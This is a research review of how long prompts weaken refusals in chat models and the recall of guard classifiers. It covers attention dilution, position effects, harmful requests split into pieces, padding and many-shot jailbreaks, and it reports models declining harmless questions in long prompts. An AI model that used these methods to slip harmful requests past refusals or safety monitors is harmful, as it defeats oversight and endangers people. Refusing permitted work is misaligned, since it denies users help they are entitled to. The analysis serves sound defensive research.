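In early tests by Shah and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same task was part of a long record of earlier steps. The record makes the context longer, but it also shows the model a history of cooperation, which could itself make the model more likely to comply.

### The subject of the added text

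The effect in Llama-3.1 depended strongly on the topic of the harmless text. When Shah and colleagues replaced passages on the subject of the request with irrelevant HTML code, attack success rose much less. This difference is hard to explain by dilution alone, which predicts that equal amounts of text should raise attack success equally, whatever the text means.

The team's explanation is that the model attends to relevant text and mostly ignores irrelevant text, so only relevant text disperses its attention. This is consistent with the softmax formula if the relevant passages have higher attention scores than the HTML. But in this version of the hypothesis, length is no longer what matters. The effect is partly redirection, since particular text draws the attention that the request loses. The comparison measured only attack success, so the difference in attention is an assumption.

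The relevant passages could have worked in other ways. They read like educational material, and a harmful request next to a textbook passage may look more like schoolwork. They also supply background and vocabulary, which could help a small model write a fuller answer. More responses would then count as successful attacks even if the model did not refuse less often.

Shuffling the words of the relevant passages would help distinguish between these explanations. The shuffled text would contain the same words that compete for attention with the request, but it would no longer read like a lesson or explain anything. If it still raised attack success much more than HTML did, competition for attention would be the more likely cause.

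Hadeliya and colleagues compared four kinds of padding: random tokens, unrelated fiction, lists of other tasks, and articles and textbook passages about the type of harm. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by the relevant text, random tokens and the other tasks.

This is consistent with the Llama result because "relevant" meant different things in the two studies. For a disinformation task, the padding could be an encyclopedia article about propaganda. Such text competes for attention but also carries its own harm signal, and the team noted in advance that it might raise refusals. The ranking probably also reflects the agent's ability. Lists of other tasks compete with the agent's real instructions, and random tokens are unlike a model's usual input, so both may make the agent worse at its job. Grok 4 Fast showed no similar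 ranking.

Book text had only small effects in the test of 15 models, which fits the idea that irrelevant text has little influence. But nobody tested those models with text on the subject of the request, so it's unclear whether they are robust to filler in general or only to filler they can easily ignore.

### When longer prompts bring more refusals

In some models, added text increases refusal. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful agent tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens. Dilution alone cannot explain this increase, because it can only weaken the harm signal. Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that safety training caused the extra refusals. The model's performance on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, which suggests that it often refused because it could no longer process the prompt properly. At 800,000 tokens, however, it refused less than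 at 200,000, even though its abilities had declined further.

GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length, so its refusals persist under long padding of this kind. However, because the refusal rate stayed near its ceiling, it does not show whether the underlying signal weakened.

Newer models also decline to answer harmless questions more often in long prompts. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models a reference work about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, in versions from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens long, and asked questions about it. Some questions contained a false detail, such as the wrong width for a star, which the model was supposed to correct. The table shows how often the models declined these questions. Three of the models could not take the longest prompts.

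| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 70% | 90% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 32% | 22% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 13% | 36% | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 9% | 15% | – |

The models rarely accepted the false detail instead. This happened in at most 8.3% of responses for any combination of model, length and text format.

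Loss of access to the text doesn't fully explain these refusals. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 70% of the questions with a false detail, although every model answered at least 98% of ordinary factual questions about the same text correctly. Haiku could evidently find facts of this kind but didn't use them to contradict the user, either because it was avoiding disagreement or because its confidence had fallen too low.

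These questions were harmless, so the refusals are not direct evidence about harm recognition, but they affect how to interpret refusal rates for harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in short prompts, all because it recognizes the harm. In long prompts, it might recognize the harm in only 60 but decline another 35 because it is unsure what the text contains. Its refusal rate would still be 95%, even though it recognized harm much less often. Researchers can detect this by putting harmless requests of the same form into the same long prompts. If the model declines many of those too, its refusals of harmful requests are weak evidence that it noticed the harm.

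### Stated and inferred harm

The study of 15 models found much larger failures when no single passage stated the harmful request. In these tests, the researchers split each request into two, three or four pieces, and the model had to combine them to work out what the prompt was asking for. With three pieces, each depended on the one before. With four, the model also had to infer a missing link. The table gives the average safety scores from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*

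| Form of the request | No book text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated word for word | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two pieces | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three pieces | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four pieces | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Most of the difference between stated and split requests is present even without book text, so dilution by filler cannot be the cause of that part. Some of the difference may come from the design, because the pieces of a split request contain factual details that belong in the answer. A model can fulfil the request largely by combining those details, which a request stated word for word does not supply.

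Adding 64,000 tokens of book text lowered the average score for split requests by about 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for stated ones. Dilution could explain the larger drop. The pieces of a split request contain fewer openly harmful words, and an independent model found a hint of harm in at least one piece for only 54% of the split requests. If safety heads give such pieces lower attention scores, less filler is needed to dilute them. In the example head, lowering a 40-token passage's score from 3 to 1 would reduce its share of the attention among 16,000 filler tokens from 4.8% to 0.7%.

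However, results for individual models differ considerably from the average. GPT-oss-120b fell from 91% to 40% on split requests, but Qwen3-next-80b-thinking rose from 44% to 60% and Gemini-2.5-flash from 8% to 22%. We would not expect such increases if longer text always weakened the harm signal. These models could have missed some of the pieces in a long text, since a model that never works out the request also gets a good safety score.

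That explanation is unlikely for the models that got worse. Three models correctly reconstructed 95% to 100% of harmless requests split in the same way, at every length. One of them, Gemini-3-flash, had safety scores of 2%, 2% and 14% on the three kinds of split harmful request at 64,000 tokens. It could find and combine the pieces, but it rarely refused the resulting request. If dilution is responsible, it must affect the attention heads that detect harm much more than the heads that gather information for an answer.

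More reasoning before the answer improved safety. On split requests with no book text, GPT-oss-120b's safety score was 72% at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. At 64,000 tokens, the scores were 12%, 40% and 63%. The added text therefore lowered the score by 60 percentage points at low effort and 29 at high effort.

The written reasoning suggests what went wrong. The researchers classified 900 responses from GPT-oss-20b to split requests at 16,000 tokens. At low effort, the model put the pieces together without recognizing the result as harmful in 72.7% of cases, and in another 20.3% it gave a warning but complied anyway. At high effort, these shares were 13.0% and 10.0%. The model thus appears to fail at low effort mainly because it doesn't recognize harm, not because it recognizes harm and complies anyway, although a model may register harm without writing about it.

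These results are compatible with dilution, because a model that reasons at length may restate the scattered request in one sentence close to the end of the prompt. Its safety heads can then attend to a short harmful span. But longer reasoning also lets the model compare the request with its rules, which would help even if attention did not contribute to the failure. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports that long reasoning can also weaken refusal.

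*LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced LongSafetyBench, which scores recognition of harm and safe behaviour separately. It has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on texts that average 41,900 tokens. The options typically represent four outcomes: the model misunderstood the task, did not find the relevant information, noticed the harm but went along with it, or noticed the harm and responded safely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose one of the two options that show awareness of harm in 63.0% of cases, but the safe one in only 43.2%. Across six small open models, 27% to 44% of choices showed no awareness of harm, and another 15% to 32% showed awareness without a safe response.

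Dilution is usually proposed as a cause of failures in which the model does not notice the harm. It could also cause failures in which the model notices the harm but still complies, if it leaves the harm signal strong enough to notice but too weak to trigger a refusal. The test may overstate how often models notice harm, because an answer option that points out the harm can alert a model that would not have noticed it unprompted.

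The benchmark is less informative about the effect of length. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of longer texts. Raising the limit to 128,000 tokens therefore mostly restored the original text, including any harmful parts, rather than adding filler. With the higher limit, Llama's score for safe responses rose from 43.2% to 49.3%, while the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 51.4% to 49.6%.

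Five of the six models scored lowest on the tasks in which the entire text was harmful. Dilution predicts that these tasks would be the easiest, because they contain no harmless text to compete for attention. However, the tasks use either crime fiction or long series of harmful example dialogues. A model may have good reason to treat crimes in a novel as harmless, and the example dialogues may teach it to comply. The low scores therefore show that dilution is not the only cause of failure in long prompts, but they are not a fair test of it.

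### What behaviour can show about the cause

Behavioural tests can rule out some rival explanations in particular cases. Llama and Qwen cannot have learned compliance from the prompt, because the passages that raised attack success were harmless and contained no examples of a model complying. The rise in successful answers also rules out a general loss of ability.

These experiments cannot separate dilution from redirection or unfamiliarity. Chen and colleagues kept the harmful share of the prompt constant for guard models by repeating the unsafe text as the prompt grew, but none of the tests of chat models and agents did this.

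Training experiments provide some evidence on whether models fail in long prompts because their safety training used short ones. If so, long training examples should help more than short examples with the same content. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about harmful material paired with safe answers, with or without the accompanying long texts. Both versions also included ordinary long-context tasks. Short examples raised Llama's safe-response score from 43.2% to 50.4%, and long examples raised it to 54.5%. Qwen's score rose from 51.4% to 59.1% with short examples and to 63.7% with long ones.

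Nearly two thirds of the improvement thus came without any long safety examples, which suggests that unfamiliar length is at most part of the problem. The rest has more than one possible explanation. Training on long examples makes long prompts familiar, but it could also train safety heads to score harmful words further above filler, which would counteract dilution.

The rate at which refusals decline with length is also inconclusive, because it depends on how much signal a refusal requires. A model that refuses only when the example head gives the request at least 20% of its attention would stop refusing at about 3,200 tokens of filler. If 2% were enough, it would keep refusing up to about 39,000 tokens. The same mechanism can therefore produce an early failure, as in Llama, or almost no failure at 16,000 tokens, as in most of the 15 larger models. Unless researchers measure the refusal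 component in the same prompts, they can choose a threshold to fit almost any decline.

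## Experiments that move the harmful request within the prompt

In the main placement experiment on harmful requests, models refused more often when the request came at the very end of a long prompt than when it came at the start. Dilution alone cannot explain this. Filler draws the decision token's attention away from the request equally wherever it is placed, but only filler before the request can weaken the request's encoding, so a request at the end should, if anything, be the hardest to recognize. The difference is probably due to position bias, a model's tendency to use some parts of its input more than others regardless of what they contain.

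### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked models 2,655 real Google queries, each placed after 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They varied the position of that passage. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it saw only the right passage, and 56.1% when it saw no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages.

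A second test removed almost all meaning from the task by giving the model up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asking it to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the right pair was in the middle. Putting the question before the pairs as well as after them made lookup almost perfect. When the question comes first, the model can encode the match in the right pair's tokens as it reads them, so it relies less on finding them afterwards. The same change barely helped with the Wikipedia passages.

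These models were from 2023, and the curve has since changed. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with the relevant item at six depths. The models generally did best when the item was near the end. Llama-3 and Llama-3.2 still tended to favour the start, but in long inputs an item in the middle was often easier to use than one at the start. The five models in Eliav's 2026 tests found facts almost perfectly, so position is unlikely to have a strong effect on such questions at 64,000 tokens.

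### Why models favour the start or the end

A bias toward the start of the prompt can come from the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each attends equally to every token the mask allows. After one layer, the third token's activation is an equal mix of all three inputs, and the second token's is an equal mix of the first two. The second layer mixes these activations again, so the third token's activation becomes 61% first input, 28% second and 11% third. After three layers, it is 79%, 18% and 4%.

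Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this happens even when attention is not equal, provided the weights in the network stay bounded. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$'s content that comes from input $j$ after $t$ layers of attention. For every input after the first,

$$P_{ij} \le C\,(1-(j-1)\,\epsilon)^t$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks with each layer, and it shrinks faster for later inputs, so in the limit only the first input is left.

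Real models do not collapse in this way, partly because each layer adds its output to the existing activation instead of replacing it. If each layer in the example mixes the attention average half and half with the token's existing activation, then after three layers the third token gets 45% of its content from the first input, 25% from the second and 30% from its own input, so the middle input has the least influence. Chowdhury (2026) derived a U-shaped curve of this kind for deep networks in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* and found it in untrained versions of Qwen2 and GPT-2. Standard training did not remove it, although Chowdhury does not claim that the bias cannot be overcome.

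Position encoding adds a preference for recent text. Most current open models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. For one pair of components that match perfectly at distance zero, the contribution at distance $\Delta$ is proportional to $\cos(\Delta\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the rotation per token. Different pairs rotate at different speeds and fall out of phase as the distance grows, so distant tokens tend to get lower scores. Wu and colleagues describe how this decay within each layer trades off against the advantage that early tokens build up across layers. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add the effect of keeping the existing activation and find that the combination often gives a U-shaped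 profile.

The curve can occur without rotary encoding. Chowdhury's untrained networks had the same curve with and without it. MPT-30B-Instruct also did worst in the middle, and instead of rotary encoding it subtracts a penalty from the attention score for each token of distance.

The role of training data is less clear. Liu and colleagues found the U-shaped curve in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so instruction data cannot be its only source. But safety training could add another bias. If refusals in the training data nearly always come right after the request, a model may learn to refuse what it has just read. Retrieval tests would not reveal this bias, because it would affect only refusal.

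### Requests at the start, in the middle and at the end

Shah and colleagues placed harmful requests at different positions in 20,000 tokens of harmless text on the same subject. The requests were about 100 tokens long, or 0.5% of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied most when the request came first, and both the attack success rate and the non-refusal rate fell steadily as the request moved toward the end. A browser agent built on GPT-4o also completed more harmful tasks when the task came before rather than after the page content and the record of earlier actions. This was true of plain requests and several kinds of attack prompt.

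The result for requests at the start helps to locate the failure, because later text cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens. The later text must have weakened the transfer of the harm signal to the decision token or changed how the model responds to that signal.

Shah and colleagues suggest two conflicting explanations. One is that models pay more attention to the start of the prompt and give late instructions lower priority, and the other is that they give more weight to nearby tokens. If Llama gave late requests low priority, it would often ignore them, and ignored requests count as non-refusals. But non-refusals were rarest when the request came at the end, so the second explanation fits better.

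Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by contrast, refused least when the request was between a quarter and half of the way through the text, but it also gave the fewest harmful answers there. It seems to have missed many of these requests altogether. It processed requests at the beginning and end more reliably, and refused more of them at the end. However, the sentence introducing the request also changed with its position, and requests in the middle interrupted the text, so some of the difference between positions may come from the wording.

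Hadeliya and colleagues placed random tokens either before or after the description of a harmful agent task. GPT-4.1-nano's and Grok 4 Fast's ability to carry out the task declined faster when the tokens came after the description. The team attributes this to distance, since training rarely requires models to attend across such a large gap between an instruction and its execution.

This result is compatible with the one for Llama, where text after the request increased harmful answers, because distance can weaken both a model's ability to follow the task and its tendency to refuse. The outcome depends on which fails first. In Llama, with 20,000 tokens of related prose, refusal failed first. The agents were given up to 200,000 random tokens, which also damaged their performance on harmless tasks. The comparison of positions covers task scores, not refusal rates, so extra refusals could also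 explain some of the lower scores.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that position had almost no effect. The pieces of split harmful requests were placed near the start, in the early middle, in the late middle or near the end of the book text, always followed by the same neutral question. GPT-oss-120b's safety score varied little between the four regions. A position effect could have been hidden if the model overlooked some pieces, but it reliably reconstructed harmless requests split in the same way, so it probably missed few.

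The result may be flat partly because GPT-oss-120b reasons before it answers and can restate the pieces while reasoning, which makes their original position less important. Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 usually start their answer or refusal directly after the prompt.

The distance between the pieces mattered more than their position, at least in one model. The table shows safety scores averaged over the three kinds of split request. "Nearby" means the pieces were within a window covering a quarter of the text.

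| Model and arrangement | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b, side by side | 92.3% | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b, nearby | 78.7% | 67.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b, spread out | 77.0% | 68.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-oss-20b, side by side | 78.7% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-oss-20b, nearby | 80.2% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-oss-20b, spread out | 75.7% | 74.7% | 66.7% |

For GPT-oss-120b, spreading the pieces of the harmful request over a quarter of the text instead of all of it made no difference, but putting them side by side raised the score by about 18 percentage points on average. This is consistent with separation affecting how the model encodes the request. When the pieces are adjacent, the tokens of a later piece can easily attend to an earlier one, and their activations may then represent the complete request. When other text separates the pieces, the model has to combine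 them later. Even with adjacent pieces, the score fell by 13 points between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, so separation is not the only cause of the decline. Putting the pieces side by side did not clearly help GPT-oss-20b.

The scores for requests stated word for word also limit how large a position effect can be in newer models. The study placed these requests at random, so about 25 of the 100 would have been in the first quarter of the text. Even if a model that scored 98% had both its failures there, it would still have scored about 92% in that quarter. The effect that Shah and colleagues found in Llama is therefore unlikely to occur with unrelated text in the nine models that scored at least 98%, although related text might still produce it.

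### Position and the detection of harmful text

Results differ when a model has to find harmful text instead of responding to a request. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three small chat models to list the toxic, offensive or hateful sentences in prompts of 1,500 tokens. The harmful sentences made up a quarter of the text and appeared in its first, middle or last third. The models generally found them most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last.

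Dilution of encoding can explain the poor results at the end. The instruction came before the sentences, so about 1,000 tokens of other text separated it from the sentences in the last third. The attention of their tokens was also spread over more earlier text. The U-shaped curve and distance from the decision token can't explain the poor results, since both predict good results at the end.

Another possible explanation is the answer format. The models had to list the harmful sentences by number, in ascending order. If the harmful sentences were all in the last third, a model first had to pass over about 33 harmless ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that the models flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often the wrong ones. A model that flags several harmless sentences early may therefore end its list before it reaches the harmful ones.

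Mistral-7B was an exception, with slightly better results in the middle than at the start on two of the three datasets. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest this comes from sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to a limited number of preceding tokens. This explanation is doubtful because the original Mistral-7B's window was 4,096 tokens, longer than the whole prompt.

Chen and colleagues found that guard models' unsafe recall on user prompts followed a U-shaped curve: it was higher when the unsafe text was at the very start or end than when it was in between. The gap between average recall at the two ends and at the three middle positions grew from 6.7 percentage points at 256 words to 30.9 at about 16,000 words.

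The gap between positions can grow with prompt length even if position bias stays the same. Suppose that being in the middle lowers the attention score of a 40-token harmful span from 3 to 2. With 250 filler tokens, the span's share of the attention falls from 76% to 54%, a factor of 1.4. With 16,000, the same drop in score reduces its share from 4.8% to 1.8%, a factor of 2.6. Position bias and dilution therefore make each other worse, and a middle position that hardly matters in a short prompt can determine whether the model recognizes the harm in a long one.

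When the prompts doubled in length to about 32,000 words, recall for requests at the end dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%, and the end's advantage over other positions shrank. In English, 32,000 words is roughly 40,000 tokens or more, which may be close to or beyond the length some of the guards can handle.

When the guards checked a model's response instead of a user's prompt, recall was highest for harmful content at the start at every length, and was no better at the end than in the middle. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the chat format, with guards looking for instructions at both ends of a user's message but judging a response mainly by how it begins. The guards would have learned to do this because a response that opens with a refusal is usually safe, while one that opens with agreement may not be.

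Individual guards differed greatly. At 8,000 to 16,000 words, the gap between the ends and the middle was 44 percentage points in NemotronReasoning-4B and 38 in both GuardReasoner-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and PolyGuard-7B were robust at these lengths, while WildGuard-7B and ShieldGemma-9B detected almost nothing in any position. The architecture-based theories of position bias apply to all of these models, so the differences suggest that training strongly influences how much the bias matters.

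### Best detected and least refused at the start

Harmful sentences were easiest to detect at the start of a prompt, but models were least likely to refuse harmful requests placed there. The table compares these results with the two main explanations of position effects.

| Test | Result | Account it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, Llama-3.1 | Most compliance at the start, least at the end | Distance from the decision token |
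| Shah and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | Fewest refusals and fewest harmful answers in the middle | Lost in the middle |
| Hadeliya and colleagues, agents | Lower task scores when padding follows the task | Distance from the decision token |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, GPT-oss-120b | Almost no effect | Neither |
| Ghorbanpour and Fraser, chat models | Best detection at the start, worst at the end | Neither |
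| Chen and colleagues, guards on prompts | Best detection at both ends | Lost in the middle |
| Chen and colleagues, guards on responses | Best detection at the start, end no better than the middle | Neither |

Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. Ghorbanpour and Fraser told their models to look for harm before showing them the text. The models could therefore judge each sentence as they read it, and they only had to answer with a list of numbers. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the harmful text was itself the instruction, and nothing in the prompt told the model to look for harm. The model had to recognize the harm anyway, and that recognition had to override its tendency to comply.

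*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested a system prompt that asked the model to consider whether the combined information could be harmful, and the results suggest that this difference matters. The average safety score on split requests rose from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 also refused more harmless requests on sensitive subjects (13.3% instead of 2.3%). With four pieces and 64,000 tokens of book text, GPT-4.1's score rose from 13% to 67%. A system prompt comes at the start, so an instruction there can still work with 64,000 tokens between it and the answer.

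The tests also differed in scale. One experiment used 1,500-token prompts in which a quarter of the text was harmful, so even a harmful sentence at the start was within 1,500 tokens of the decision token. Shah and colleagues put 20,000 tokens after a request that made up 0.5% of the prompt. Distance could have a large effect in their test even if it had little in the shorter one.

The measures also differ. A refusal rate depends on whether the harm signal reaches the decision token and is strong enough there to stop an answer, but a detection score can be high even when the signal would not lead to a refusal. A model could therefore encode the harm of a request at the start of the prompt well and still comply with it.

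Guard models fit the distance account less well. They also judge the whole prompt at its last token, yet they detect unsafe text better at the start than in the middle. But guard models are trained to detect harm anywhere in the prompt, while chat models are mostly trained to refuse the latest request. The distance effect in Llama may therefore come more from its safety training than from a general weakness of attention over long distances.

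Shah and colleagues suggest that systems for long documents should place the user's request at the end. That would probably make a model like Llama refuse more harmful requests, but it might not help a guard that reads the same prompt, especially a very long one.

Measuring activations with the request placed first in some prompts and last in others would test these explanations more directly. If distance is the problem, a request at the start should produce a normal harmfulness signal at its own last token but a smaller refusal component at the decision token. If diluted encoding is the problem, the harmfulness signal at the request's own tokens should already be weaker when the request comes last. If the problem is a bias learned from safety training, the harmfulness signal should reach the decision token from either position but produce a strong refusal component only when the request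 is recent.

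## Safety classifiers: from text length to attention to verdict

A chat model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it and complied anyway. Guard models give a cleaner test of harm recognition because they only label text safe or unsafe and have no request to fulfil. Most also give their verdict in a word or two, so researchers can compare the model's score for "unsafe" at the decision token with how that token's attention is distributed over the text.

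### Harmful sentences in a list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked small chat versions of Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral to list the harmful sentences in a prompt. The sentences came mostly from tweets and Wikipedia comments. Besides position, they varied the proportion of sentences that were harmful. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences, recall (the share of harmful sentences found) fell for all three models. Recall rose when they kept the prompt length fixed and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Length can't explain this second result, so the proportion of harmful text matters in itself.

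Text length may also affect the verdict without acting through attention. Shown one sentence at a time, Llama-3 caught 89% of the hateful sentences but also flagged about 60% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag about 126 sentences from a list of 20 hateful and 180 harmless ones if it saw each separately. In long lists, however, the number it flagged was close to the true number of hateful sentences, so it would have to leave out more than 100 of those 126. Some of the sentences left out would be hateful even if the model attended to each one as closely as before. A guard that gives one verdict on a whole text avoids this problem.

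### Guard models in texts of up to 32,000 words

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark for safety classifiers from short texts in 17 existing test collections, where each text was already labeled safe or unsafe. They discarded every Wikipedia passage that any of several classifiers marked unsafe, then embedded each short text in the remaining Wikipedia text to make documents of about 250 to 32,000 words. The benchmark has 17,600 documents containing an unsafe text and 12,800 containing a safe one.

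They tested 13 guards. Two have a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe under a strict setting and safe under a loose one, so the results have 15 entries. The table gives unsafe recall for six of them and the average of all 15.

| Guard | 250 words | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
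| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Average of all 15 entries | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% |

The average fell by 50 percentage points, but the size of the drop varied widely between guards. WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard started within 3 points of each other, yet by 4,000 words WildGuard missed most unsafe texts while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had barely declined. Some of WildGuard's decline comes from formatting failures. At 32,000 words, 40% of its outputs contained no readable verdict, and the scoring counts these as errors. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard writes out its reasoning before it answers, but that alone doesn't explain its robustness, since GuardReasoner-8B and NemotronReasoning-4B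 also write out their reasoning and fell to 44.5% and 14.6%.

Recall on safe texts changed by only 1.3 points on average. It dropped in the four entries with many unreadable outputs and rose in the other 11. Most guards labeled more of both the harmful and the safe texts as safe, as we would expect if the harm signal gets weaker. If long texts made the guards less accurate in general, we would expect more errors on both kinds of text.

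The three-label guards show the weakening in more detail. At 250 words, Qwen3Guard-Gen labelled 56.5% of the unsafe texts "unsafe" and another 31.4% "controversial". At 16,000 words the figures were 31.1% and 31.7%, and at 32,000 they were 10.3% and 23.1%. The share labelled "unsafe" therefore fell before the share labelled "controversial" did.

Dilution alone does not predict every result. NemotronGuardV2 caught more unsafe texts at 32,000 words than at 4,000, and two other guards improved slightly between 16,000 and 32,000.

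### Harmless filler and repeated harm

In these texts, the share of harmless text grows with length. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues made a second set of 8,800 texts in which copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole length. The averages here cover the 13 guards, using the strict setting for the two that have one.

| Text around the unsafe passage | 250 words | 32,000 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
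| Harmless Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Copies of the same passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

If the results are taken at face value, length alone accounts for about a third of the loss and the harmless text accounts for the rest. This is the best available evidence against unfamiliar length as the main cause, because the repeated texts were just as long.

The split is rough because repetition also adds evidence. Even at 250 words, the copies raised recall by 9 points, and a 32,000-word text can contain hundreds of them. If the extra copies kept pushing the guards towards "unsafe", they offset part of the loss from length, and the true length effect is larger than 17.9 points. But hundreds of identical paragraphs are unusual input, which could itself have lowered recall and made the length effect look too large.

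In six of the guards, average recall on many-shot jailbreak prompts fell from 93.3% at 4,000 words to 39.4% at around 60,000. These prompts consist mostly of varied harmful material, so harmless filler can't explain the drop. This suggests that length, or something else besides dilution, can greatly reduce recall. One of the six, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, accounts for some of the misses because it gave no readable verdict on 88% of these prompts.

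Recall also depends on the kind of filler. Chen and colleagues inserted the same 800 passages into real chat conversations, source code and Chinese Wikipedia text. For six guards, recall at 32,000 words was 27.3% in conversations, 38.7% in Chinese text and 49.0% in code. Text length can't explain these differences. Code presumably draws less attention from the heads that detect harmful language. Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in chat models, where HTML raised attack success less than relevant prose did.

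Filler on the same subject as the unsafe passage hurt the guard's performance slightly less than random filler did, by 1.7 to 4.5 points at every length. We would expect the opposite if related text simply competed harder for attention. Chen and colleagues suggest that related filler keeps the topic of risk active, which makes the guard more likely to return an "unsafe" verdict. The related passages had all passed the filter, so any harm signal in them was too weak to trigger that verdict by itself.

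### How much does the first document do?

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without harmless Wikipedia documents retrieved for each query. Adding five documents changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. A single document was enough to cause most of the changes, and going up to ten added few more. The paper concludes that length is unlikely to be the main cause, which at first seems to contradict dilution.

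The count of changed verdicts does not show how many went from right to wrong. For Llama Guard 3, that share was 50.4% with one document, so gains and losses almost cancelled out, and 75.1% with ten, so the net loss was about half of all changes. For Llama Guard 4, the share rose from 55.1% to 94.7%. In these two guards, then, more documents caused a growing drift towards "safe". The two GPT-oss models were much more stable, as GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was in the longer texts.

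The documents also pushed verdicts towards "safe" on 1,569 safe queries chosen because they look harmful, and most of the verdict changes on these queries were corrections. Dilution could produce both effects, since a guard that attends less to alarming words will raise fewer false alarms and miss more real harm. A simpler possible explanation is that the guard treats encyclopedia text as a sign that the query is safe. She and colleagues mention this possibility, but their experiment can't distinguish it from dilution.

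### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues measured attention from the decision token in six guards: Llama Guard 3, NemotronGuardV2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard. They added up the attention weights on the unsafe passage in each head, then averaged over all heads and layers. When harmless filler lengthened the text from 250 to 32,000 words, this average fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard. When the filler was copies of the unsafe passage, attention to unsafe text rose.

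A drop by a factor of 3 to 5 is small for a text that became 128 times longer. The softmax formula gives a similar drop for a head with a strong attention sink. Over this range, attention would fall by a factor of about 5 in the example head with a sink and about 40 in the one without. In the guards, as the filler grew, attention shifted to it from the unsafe passage and, in most guards, slightly from the sink and the other fixed parts of the prompt.

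The next step is the logit margin. Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit, and the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe})$$

A margin of 2 means "unsafe" is 7.4 times as likely as "safe", and a margin of −1 means "safe" is 2.7 times as likely as "unsafe". Any positive margin gives an "unsafe" verdict. With harmless filler, the average margin on unsafe texts was smaller at 32,000 words than at 250 in all six guards, and in several guards the margins for many texts fell below zero. With copies of the unsafe passage instead of filler, most guards' margins stayed the same or grew slightly.

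This suggests that the 17.9-point loss with repeated text came largely from the seven guards outside this group. Those seven include WildGuard and ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's base model has a context window of about 8,000 tokens, so ShieldGemma could not have processed the longest texts properly in any case.

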